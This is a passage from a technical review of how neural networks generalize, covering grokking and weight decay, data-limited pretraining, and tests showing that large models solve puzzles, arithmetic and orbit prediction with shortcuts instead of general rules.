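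Liu and colleagues then varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, giving each run 100,000 steps. They distinguished four outcomes.

| Outcome | 90% training accuracy | 90% accuracy on new pairs | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | Yes | No | |
| Confusion | No | No | |

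A decoder that learned fast memorized the data when weight decay was low and fitted nothing when it was strong. Grokking occurred at settings between those that led to comprehension and those that led to memorization, so Liu and colleagues regard it as a symptom of poorly tuned training.

They also trained a transformer on addition modulo 53. A two-dimensional projection of its embeddings showed no structure while the network was only memorizing, but formed a circle once the network answered new pairs perfectly. A circle suits this task because the numbers wrap around from 52 to 0. Moderate weight decay in the decoder considerably shortened the delay between memorizing and generalizing, though it had not helped in the simpler model. Strong dropout in the decoder reduced the delay to under 1,000 steps.

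### Efficiency and the critical dataset size

The theory of ordered embeddings explains how a network can answer new pairs, but not why training moves it away from a memorizing solution that already fits the data. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah et al., 2023) attributes this to the trade-off in the two-weight example. In the paper, a solution is efficient if it produces large logits (the scores that a network converts into probabilities) from a small parameter norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights).

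In their account, grokking occurs when the generalizing solution is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. In a simulation, the test loss never fell when they made the generalizing solution less efficient than the memorizing one, and the delay before generalization disappeared when they made both equally fast to learn.

A memorizing solution becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because it needs larger weights for each additional example it stores. A generalizing solution already gives the right answer for additional examples, so its weights don't need to grow. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorizing is more efficient.

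Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorized. As the dataset grew, these networks needed a larger parameter norm to produce the same logits, while networks that had learned the rule did not. Results varied widely across random seeds, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones, so the critical dataset size differs between runs.

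The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule if its dataset shrinks, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all pairs until the networks answered every one correctly, then continued training on a subset. Test accuracy stayed high when the subset was large but fell almost to zero when it was small, with a sharp transition between the two. Nothing in the smaller dataset contradicted the rule. Learning speed alone wouldn't predict this result, because the networks had learned the rule before the data changed.

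Near the critical size, the two solutions might coexist. In the paper's model, multiplying all the weights of a κ-layer network by c multiplies its output by c^κ, so a solution of strength s adds a penalty proportional to s^(2/κ) to the sum of squared weights. With one layer, the penalty grows with the square of the strength, and a mixture has the smallest total penalty, as in the example above. With two layers, the penalty is proportional to the strength, and the more efficient solution replaces the other completely. With more layers, even a small amount of a second solution adds a disproportionately large penalty, so weight decay alone may not start the switch.

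To look for mixtures, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs. At least six ended with intermediate test accuracy, one at 83%. Others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. The researchers suspect that many of the six would also have generalized fully with more training, so these runs are weak evidence of a stable mixture.

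The range of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs is 12–16% of the total, and Varma and colleagues place the critical size somewhat below it. The 40% figure from Liu and colleagues is much higher, but it is the share of data needed to determine an ordered representation in a problem with ten numbers, not a general minimum for grokking.

### Decay changes the speed more than the endpoint

Doubling λ doubles the weight-decay penalty on both solutions, so it shouldn't affect which one has the smaller penalty. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that final test accuracy after ungrokking would not depend on decay strength. They found that the curves for different strengths almost coincided.

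*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, seems to contradict this. Xu trained transformers on both addition and multiplication modulo 97 at once, with a learning rate of 0.001 and three random seeds for each decay strength. The table shows the average number of steps before a network answered 90% of new additions correctly. The last column shows that number multiplied by ηλ.

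| Weight decay λ | Steps to 90% on new additions | Steps × ηλ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9.8 |
| 0 | Not reached | |

The product of λ and the time changes little as λ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the time is roughly inversely proportional to the weight decay, as in the two-weight example. If the same relationship held at λ = 0.01, the time would be about a million steps, four times as long as Xu's longest runs.

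The two results are compatible because Varma and colleagues measured the final outcome of training, while Xu measured how long networks take to reach it. All of Xu's networks with weight decay learned both operations. Those without it trained for 50,000 to 250,000 steps, which is too short to tell whether a network would never generalize or would do so very slowly.

Earlier experiments produced grokking without weight decay, although Varma and colleagues note that it was slower and often much harder to obtain. They suggest that gradient descent itself has a weak bias toward efficient solutions, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of this bias and the weight decay. Uselis and colleagues used one known bias of this kind, toward the widest margin, in their proof about factored representations.

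A network with large initial weights can also generalize without weight decay. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) multiplied the initial weights of a two-layer network by 8 and set λ to 0. The network learned addition modulo 97, with a shorter delay than a network with weak decay. But they also held the overall size of the weights constant during training, which is itself a form of regularization. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a network can generalize without any limit on its weights.

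*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026), another single-author preprint, reports a threshold instead of a gradual slowdown. In 210 runs on addition modulo 97, a fitted curve put the boundary between memorizing and generalizing at λ = 0.0158, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0109 to 0.0200. Above the boundary, stronger decay again made networks generalize sooner, after 1,090 epochs at λ = 0.1 and 83 at λ = 2.

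A threshold in λ may reflect whether a model eventually generalizes or only how long it takes, because any run that exceeds its fixed time limit counts as a failure. The threshold also varies with the setup. It was 0.0077 when Verma pooled four arithmetic operations and 0.051 for a multilayer perceptron, so 0.0158 is not a general minimum.

### When decay is too strong

Strong decay can prevent a network from fitting its data. In the two-weight example, the score at the end of training is 50/(5 + λ), which is 9.8 for λ = 0.1 but only 5, half the target, for λ = 5. AdamW similarly limits a weight to a size of about 1/λ, because it typically moves the weight by at most about η per step, and growth stops once the shrinkage ηλw equals η.

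Clauw and colleagues found that networks with λ = 10 or 50 did not generalize. Their learning rate was 0.03, so the factor 1 − ηλ in the standard form of AdamW is 0.7 for λ = 10 and −0.5 for λ = 50. At λ = 50, every step reverses the sign of each weight and halves its size before adding the gradient term. No network could keep what it has learned under those conditions, so we can infer little from this failure about which solution decay favors.

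The same calculation shows why λ values from different studies aren't directly comparable. Clauw and colleagues' moderate setting of λ = 2 shrinks weights 60 times as fast per step as Xu's strongest setting of λ = 1.

In Verma's transformers, λ = 10 made all attention heads identical. Heads are parallel units that normally differ in which positions they draw on. The largest network, with 85 million parameters, collapsed even at λ = 1, where a network with 0.82 million parameters reliably learned the rule. The patterns had a cosine similarity of 1, so high similarity inside a network can indicate collapse rather than abstraction.

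Weight decay may also weaken the generalizing solution specifically, as it did in Nguyen and Reddy's model when applied to the copying weight. But in an experiment by Singh and colleagues, cited by Varma and colleagues, a similar ability survived with weight decay and disappeared without it. The results may differ because the decay affected different weights. A penalty on all weights favors the more efficient solution, but a penalty on the copying weight alone can only work against copying.

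### Losing the rule again

Ungrokking happens when a network loses a learned rule because its dataset has shrunk. In "anti-grokking", which Prakash and Martin reported in 2026, the network loses the rule late in training even though the data stays the same. Verma looked for anti-grokking in 20 runs of 20,000 epochs each, with five seeds per weight decay strength.

| Weight decay λ | Runs that kept the rule |
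|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 5 |
| 1.0 | 3 of 5 |
| 2.0 | 4 of 5 |

In one long run, test accuracy fell to 46% and the attention heads became almost identical again. Verma concludes that such losses are more common with stronger decay, but a difference of one or two runs out of five could easily be chance.

Circuit efficiency doesn't predict this loss, because Verma's networks kept training on half of all pairs, far more than the critical size Varma and colleagues estimated for a similar task. The cause is still unclear. Prakash and Martin associate the collapse with a particular statistical pattern in the weights, but Verma found that pattern when the network first learned the rule, long before the collapse. The two preprints may therefore describe different phenomena.

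### Language models with limited data

Language model developers commonly use a weight decay of λ = 0.1, a value that comes from training on plentiful text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied the case where text is limited but training can continue for as long as it is useful. They trained language models on 200 million tokens of web text, repeating the text several times.

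With standard weight decay, adding repetitions or parameters eventually raised the loss on new text. A 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, even with a tuned learning rate and number of repetitions. Weight decay was then tuned as well.

| Parameters | Best λ | Best learning rate η | ηλ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.0024 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 0.003 | 0.0048 |
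| 600 million | 3.2 | 0.001 | 0.0032 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 0.001 | 0.0032 |

The larger models needed a weight decay coefficient, λ, about 30 times the usual value. But the higher λ partly compensates for their lower learning rate, η, and the shrinkage per step, ηλ, doesn't rise steadily with model size.

With these settings, larger models always had a lower loss. The four results fit the curve 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The estimated limit is therefore 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the standard recipe. The standard recipe would need about 2.3 times as much text to reach 3.43. That limit is extrapolated from only four model sizes, but the standard recipe would still need 2.1 times as much text to match the 1.4-billion-parameter model that was actually trained.

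A lower loss on new text from the same source shows that the models overfitted less, but not that they extended a rule to combinations missing from the training text. Kim and colleagues also did not examine the models' representations. Their results are therefore clearer evidence that stronger weight decay reduces overfitting than that it reduces under-generalization.

The best decay also depends on how developers use a model. Kim and colleagues averaged the outputs of several separately trained models. The estimated limit for a large group fell from 3.34 to 3.27 when each model trained with less decay and more repetitions than would be best for it alone. They suggest that the models then overfit in ways that help them learn different features of the data. Weight decay did not help when they continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text.

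Two follow-up studies qualify the result. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that the best weight decay is higher with more computation and with less data. When a model trains on each text only once, stronger decay raises the loss at every amount of computation tested. This fits the view that decay mainly counteracts the effects of repetition.

According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), the best achievable loss also depends on batch size, the number of examples per training step. Using the same embeddings for input and output and applying weight decay to them improved the paper's results further. The experiments cover only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

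### Low effective dimension as a warning sign

A model's loss on familiar kinds of data can hide a weak representation. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for a warning sign measurable without data from the new task. They focused on how each class spreads out in the layer before the readout.

A simple measure of this spread is the participation ratio

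D = (Σvᵢ)² / Σvᵢ²

where vᵢ is the variance of a class's representations along the i-th of its principal directions, which are perpendicular to one another. Four equal variances give D = 4. If one of them is ten times as large as the other three, D is only about 1.6. Chou and colleagues also use an "effective dimension", which gives more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes.

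Researchers trained five kinds of image networks on CIFAR-10, using four learning rates, four weight decay strengths, three seeds and two optimizers. All the networks had over 99% training accuracy and 88–95% test accuracy. They then froze each network's representation and trained a linear probe on CIFAR-100, which has different classes.

Models with a lower effective dimension on CIFAR-10 tended to be less accurate on the new classes. Chou and colleagues report in a poster on the study that the correlation between dimension and accuracy on the new classes was between 0.68 and 0.95 for the five architectures. The correlation between dimension and accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself was between 0.12 and 0.76. The pattern held with both optimizers, ordinary stochastic gradient descent and AdamW.

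This finding seems to conflict with the grokking experiments, where the effective dimension of the embeddings fell sharply after the transformer learned modular addition. But those experiments tested new pairs under the same rule, and a circle in two dimensions is enough to represent that rule. CIFAR-100 requires distinctions that CIFAR-10 labels don't, and a network that has compressed each class heavily may have lost them. A low-dimensional representation can therefore capture one task well and still transfer poorly to another.

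The study's correlations cover networks that differ in both weight decay and learning rate, so they don't establish that stronger decay reduces the dimension or causes the failures. A connection is plausible because training with weight decay tends to reduce a network's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in its weight matrices, according to a 2022 result by Galanti and colleagues that Verma cites. Testing it would require varying only the decay and measuring both the dimension and the accuracy on new classes.

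Chou and colleagues also tested the warning sign on published image models pretrained on ImageNet. They compared an older and a newer version of each architecture, where the newer version had higher ImageNet accuracy. Effective dimension and a related measure of excessive compression correctly predicted the better version in 92 of 126 comparisons on other datasets, or 73%. Choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. However, the measures did poorly on the two largest vision transformers, where they were right in one of nine comparisons for one model and four of nine for the other.

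The warning sign applies only to trained networks with similar accuracy, because untrained networks have a very high dimension and generalize poorly. It also did not hold for noisy or otherwise corrupted images of the original classes, where ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

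## Under-generalization in large trained models

Researchers can retrain a small network with one factor changed, but a large language model usually costs too much to train twice. They can still examine a finished model's answers, look at its internal activations, or train it a little further and test whether what it learns carries over to other cases. These methods can't identify which training factor caused a failure, but they can help show whether a model uses one rule for all the cases that rule covers.

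### The rules behind correct answers

Beger and colleagues used grid puzzles that cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave rules with their grids, and the researchers classified each rule as intended, unintended or incorrect. An intended rule captures the concept behind the puzzle. An unintended rule fits every demonstration but misses the concept, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the demonstrations. On a sample of 192 rules, pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time.

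When o3 received the puzzles as text and could run Python code, it produced the right grid for 75.6% of them, compared with 73% for human participants. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, about 19% for Claude, and about 7% for people, or 9% excluding human rules that were too unclear to classify.

Some unintended rules were little more than lookup tables. In one puzzle, the solver must use a gray template to complete a colored shape. The model o3 ignored the template and linked the final shape in each demonstration to the number of colored cells, so its rule had a separate case for each demonstration and no principle connecting them.

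Other rules relied on a stand-in for the relevant feature. To find the bottommost of several overlapping shapes, Claude chose the color that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This works when the shapes on top hide parts of the bottom one, but it could wrongly pick a hollow frame on top of the pile, which also fills little of its box.

### How often each kind of rule carries over

Intended and unintended rules both fit the demonstrations, so the test grid shows how often each kind extends to a new case. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Beger and colleagues published for puzzles presented as text.

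| Model | Correct grids with an intended rule | Correct grids with an unintended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 264 of 275 (96%) | 76 of 137 (55%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 210 of 221 (95%) | 57 of 105 (54%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 212 of 276 (77%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |

This is fairly direct evidence of under-generalization from the demonstrations, since unintended rules failed on the new grid about half the time or more. But the comparison isn't controlled, because a puzzle whose concept is hard to recognize may also have a grid that is hard to produce. Claude's figures are lower partly because it sometimes returned the right grid in the wrong format.

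The same model may also find the concept in one run and miss it in another. The researchers ran each of 48 test cases three times. The overall share of each kind of rule was stable, but a model produced the same kind of rule all three times in only 54–56% of cases. An unintended rule in a single run is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

### What a high score leaves open

These puzzles resemble those in the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark but are simpler. The best program in the benchmark's 2024 competition solved about 54% of a private test set. A pre-release version of o3 then solved 76% of a different, semi-private set at low effort and 88% at high effort. The test puzzles aren't public, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain these scores. The models can evidently infer a new transformation from a few examples.

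The scores don't show which rule the models inferred. These benchmarks encode each puzzle's grids as digits that stand for colors, and many unintended rules used the digits' numerical order or whether they were odd or even. Beger and colleagues therefore replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "@" and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at medium effort. The table shows its accuracy in two runs on the public evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor.

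| Test set | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

The symbols carry the same information, so a solver that used only the intended concepts should do equally well with them. Beger and colleagues call the study preliminary and suspect that training on such puzzles has fitted GPT-5.2 to the digits. A simpler possible explanation is that language models read rows of digits more reliably than rows of punctuation marks. Reassigning the digits to different colors would separate the two explanations, because it changes the numerical shortcuts but keeps the format. GPT-5.2 kept most of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 with the symbols, so the digits can account for only part of that accuracy.

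In other tests, a model may not need the input. *NewtPhys* (2026) tests whether models can answer questions about physical properties in videos, such as the mass of a board game. When the researchers hid the object in question, 12 of 31 models did better. Most of the 12 were larger models, with over 13 billion parameters. A typical board game's mass is easy to guess from text alone, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model judged the object in the video.

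### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

A model's answers alone don't show whether it uses a general method or a large collection of special ones. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated how four open language models, including two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, do arithmetic internally. Their prompts were short problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers small enough that the model reads each as a single token.

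They found the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic by copying activations from one problem to another, as Chang and colleagues did. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position, where the layers from the 16th onward produce the answer. The selected components account for 96% of the model's performance on problems it solves correctly.

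About 200 neurons in each of these later layers, or 1.5% of the total, are enough to preserve most of that performance. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of certain answers when the problem fits a pattern. For example, one responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to such patterns.

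Several loose patterns can together determine a single answer. If one group of neurons boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results that end in 8, and a third boosts results from 140 to 165, only 158 is boosted by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this method a "bag of heuristics".

The researchers tested this by switching off all the neurons for one pattern. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The remaining accuracy is consistent with several patterns supporting each answer. In Pythia, another of the four models, switching off the 25 best-matching neurons per layer for each problem reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

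Pythia's narrow rules accumulated gradually during training, without anything like grokking. Copies of the model saved at different points show no sign of an earlier, different method, and the rules that lasted to the end already accounted for most of the accuracy of the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither memorization nor a robust algorithm. But even the narrow rules are somewhat general. About 26,000 different subtractions with numbers up to 1,000 have a result between 150 and 180, and a neuron that responds to all of them has grouped them by a property of the answer. Earlier work describes language models as adding numbers with periodic features that resemble those of a general method. Nikankin and colleagues consider this account incomplete.

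The more serious limit is that a rule tied to particular ranges doesn't work outside them. This would explain the collapse on longer numbers that Barman and colleagues observed in other models, but Nikankin and colleagues didn't test that link. They also note that models that process numbers one digit at a time might use a different method.

### Testing what a model learns next

Researchers can also test what a model learns easily after its original training. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this test called an inductive bias probe. Unlike with a linear probe, researchers train the whole model further and examine its new answers.

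Suppose a model has learned to predict legal moves along a line with five positions. It starts at position 1, so the sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the model on 100 labeled sequences. A model that keeps track of the position should then give any two sequences that end in the same place the same label. The researchers repeat this with 100 random labelings and compute

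R = P(same answer | same position)

D = 1 − P(same answer | different positions)

R measures whether the model respects the position, and D measures whether it distinguishes between positions. A model that always answers 1 has a perfect R but a D of 0. The published scores are rescaled so that 0 means no information and 1 is perfect.

| Network and task | Legal moves | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, five positions | 100% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
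| LSTM, five positions | 100% | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, Othello | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The LSTM, an older type of network, reads a sequence step by step. In the board game Othello, the position is the arrangement of pieces on all 64 squares. Both networks almost always made legal moves, but their new answers often didn't follow the position.

Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tend to treat two positions alike if both allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained one network to output the whole Othello board, many of its boards were wrong but allowed exactly the right moves. The network groups positions consistently, but according to its original training task instead of the board. This resembles the image networks that collapsed airplanes and dogs into one cluster because they shared a label.

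It is less clear how much a low score matters for other tasks. A transformer with random initial weights had an R of 0.71 on Othello, similar to the trained model's, and a higher D, 0.84. Yet when Vafa and colleagues trained both to judge which player had more pieces, the model already trained on Othello reached 95.6% accuracy and the other 75.4%, so its original training had taught it something useful about the board.

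Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores are also more accurate on three such tasks, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.96. They combine the two scores as R/(1 − D) and report only the absolute values of the correlations. When recalculated from the published scores of all ten networks, the correlations have the same sizes but are negative, largely because of one untrained network with a D of 0.99. R alone correlates positively with accuracy, so the relationship between the scores and accuracy depends on how one combines R and D.

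### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star and r is the distance between them.

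They used symbolic regression, an automated search for short formulas, to describe the force predictions. On five samples it returned five formulas, none of which was Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the predictions came instead from a simple method that looked up the most similar known cases by their true masses, positions and velocities, symbolic regression found the right law every time. The training data was therefore enough for a learner that already had these quantities.

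Vafa and colleagues say that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, all five samples came from the predictions of one trained network, which computes a single function, so the five formulas more likely mean that no short formula fits this function. The result is compatible with the idea of duplicated mechanisms, which *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* calls the "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis. But it isn't direct evidence, because the experiment didn't look for separate mechanisms inside the network.

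### How the input format changes the result

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to choices in the experiment's design. Vafa and colleagues' transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. Each token started with its own random vector, so the vectors initially held no information about which tokens represented neighboring places. After training, the best linear readout of a coordinate had an R² of only 0.86, too imprecise for computing distances.

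With a simpler dataset of waves, they measured how this error depends on the number of tokens V and the amount of training data D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of tokens that divide up space requires about 2.2 times as much data for the same precision. A finer division gives the network more separate symbols to relate to one another. A larger vocabulary similarly raised the data requirement in Chang and colleagues' two-step tasks.

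Liu and colleagues then gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the inputs during training fixed this, and the network then predicted orbits better than one that used tokens. Its internal representation depended on how many past positions it was given.

| Visible positions | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
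|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

When the network is given a long history of positions, it seems to fit an ellipse to them and continue it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. It can't do this well from only two positions, and it represents the force instead. The ellipse method made more accurate long-term predictions because it is less sensitive to noise, so training a network to predict orbits should favor it. The method is a real abstraction, since the same few quantities describe every orbit, but it doesn't extend to questions about force.

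These results show that the original failure isn't inherent to transformers, but they come from an easier problem. All the orbits in this experiment are around a star of the same mass, while the star's mass varied in Vafa and colleagues' data. If the mass is unknown, two positions aren't enough to predict the third, so the same remedy wouldn't work there without changes. The evidence also comes from linear probes, which can't show that the network uses the force to make its predictions. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would handle unfamiliar situations better.

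### Language models and laws they have read about

General language models have read about Newton's law of gravitation, but they may fail to recognize that it applies. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, and asked for the other 440 values. The prompt described the orbit but didn't say that the values were forces.

Anyone who guesses the inverse-square law needs only one known force to calculate the others. In the example prompt, the force is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ at (−26.06, −7.01). The squared distance from the sun is 728.3, so the force times the squared distance is 0.0212. Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other point gives the force there. Yet the models' predictions for the five solar systems tested were mostly poor, and symbolic regression didn't recover Newton's law from those predictions.

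This was a small test of models from 2025, and it required a model to recognize the law and then carry out 440 calculations in writing. Asking only for the formula, or allowing the model to use code, would have separated these two difficulties.

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) scores the law an AI system proposes separately from its predictions, using simulated universes. In one universe, gravity falls off with distance to the power of about 2.3 instead of 2. The system found the right exponent in four of five runs, but its long-term predictions were accurate enough in only one. In other runs, it made good predictions from a wrong law. The study is unfinished, with 23 of 60 planned conditions attempted, so its rates mean little, but the individual cases show that accurate prediction and a correct law can each occur without the other.

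### Further training on mathematics

The Reversal Curse concerns single facts, but a model trained on worked solutions could similarly learn the solutions instead of the method. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when this training continues for a long time.

They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on mathematical problems with solutions. Besides accuracy, they measured perplexity on the reference solutions for the test problems:

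perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · log p)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the reference solution and n is the solution's length in tokens. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones.

Between the 3rd and 10th pass through the data, accuracy on a test of school mathematics barely changed, from 75.6% to 76.4%, while perplexity rose to about 4.5 times its earlier value. The model still found the right answer about as often, but it assigned much lower probability to other valid solutions. Ruan and colleagues call this state over-memorization.

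They also compared the two versions of the model on six problem sets from other sources. The longer-trained version scored 58.1% on average and the other 60.2%. Nearly half of this difference comes from a single multiple-choice test, on which the two versions scored 12.0% and 17.9%. Without that test, the difference is about 1.2 points. Guessing among the test's four options would give 25%, so problems with the answer format may explain the low scores.

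Changes to the prompt produced a similar result. Adding a harmless opening, such as a sentence about working through the problem together, lowered accuracy by an average of 4.0 points in the longer-trained version and 1.5 in the other. Both effects point toward weaker generalization, but they are small, and each version is a single checkpoint from the same training run.

Perplexity also rose sharply in other subjects. On a programming test, it rose from 1.66 to 4.08 while accuracy improved from 38% to 51%. On difficult science questions, it rose from 4.8 to 40.5, and accuracy stayed between 22% and 25% after the second pass. The science result is less informative because the model never did better than chance on these questions, which also have four options.

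### Comparison with people

Beger and colleagues conclude that models are much less likely than people to find the intended abstraction. At least one person stated the intended rule for 476 of the 480 puzzles. When the puzzles were given as text, at least one of the three models did so for 454, and o3 alone did so for 412. But people had more attempts, roughly nine per puzzle compared with six for the three models combined.

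The gap between o3 and people on single attempts is smaller than one would expect from their shares of unintended rules. o3 gave a correct grid with an intended rule for 55% of the puzzles. People did so in 54% of their attempts, and in another 14% they gave a correct grid with a rule too unclear to classify. If the unclear rules were intended as often as the classified ones, the human figure would be about 67%.

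The comparison also varies by concept. Given text input, o3 solved 80% of the counting puzzles, while people solved 61%. On puzzles that require removing visual noise from a pattern, o3 solved 47% and people solved 89%. The noise puzzles have large output grids that the model must reproduce without error, but the rules given for them were also among the most likely to be unintended. Models often described local patterns in neighboring cells where people described objects.

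One objection is that people saw pictures while the models received digits, and people given rows of digits might also look for numerical patterns. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this, but argue that it doesn't affect their main point that a high score alone can't establish humanlike abstraction. When given pictures and access to Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, so grid accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule.

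The standard in the physics experiments is Newton's law, which few people could derive from a table of positions. Kepler predicted orbits accurately without it, so by this standard he would have under-generalized too. A fair comparison would give people and models the same data in the same format and test both on new cases where the likely shortcuts fail.
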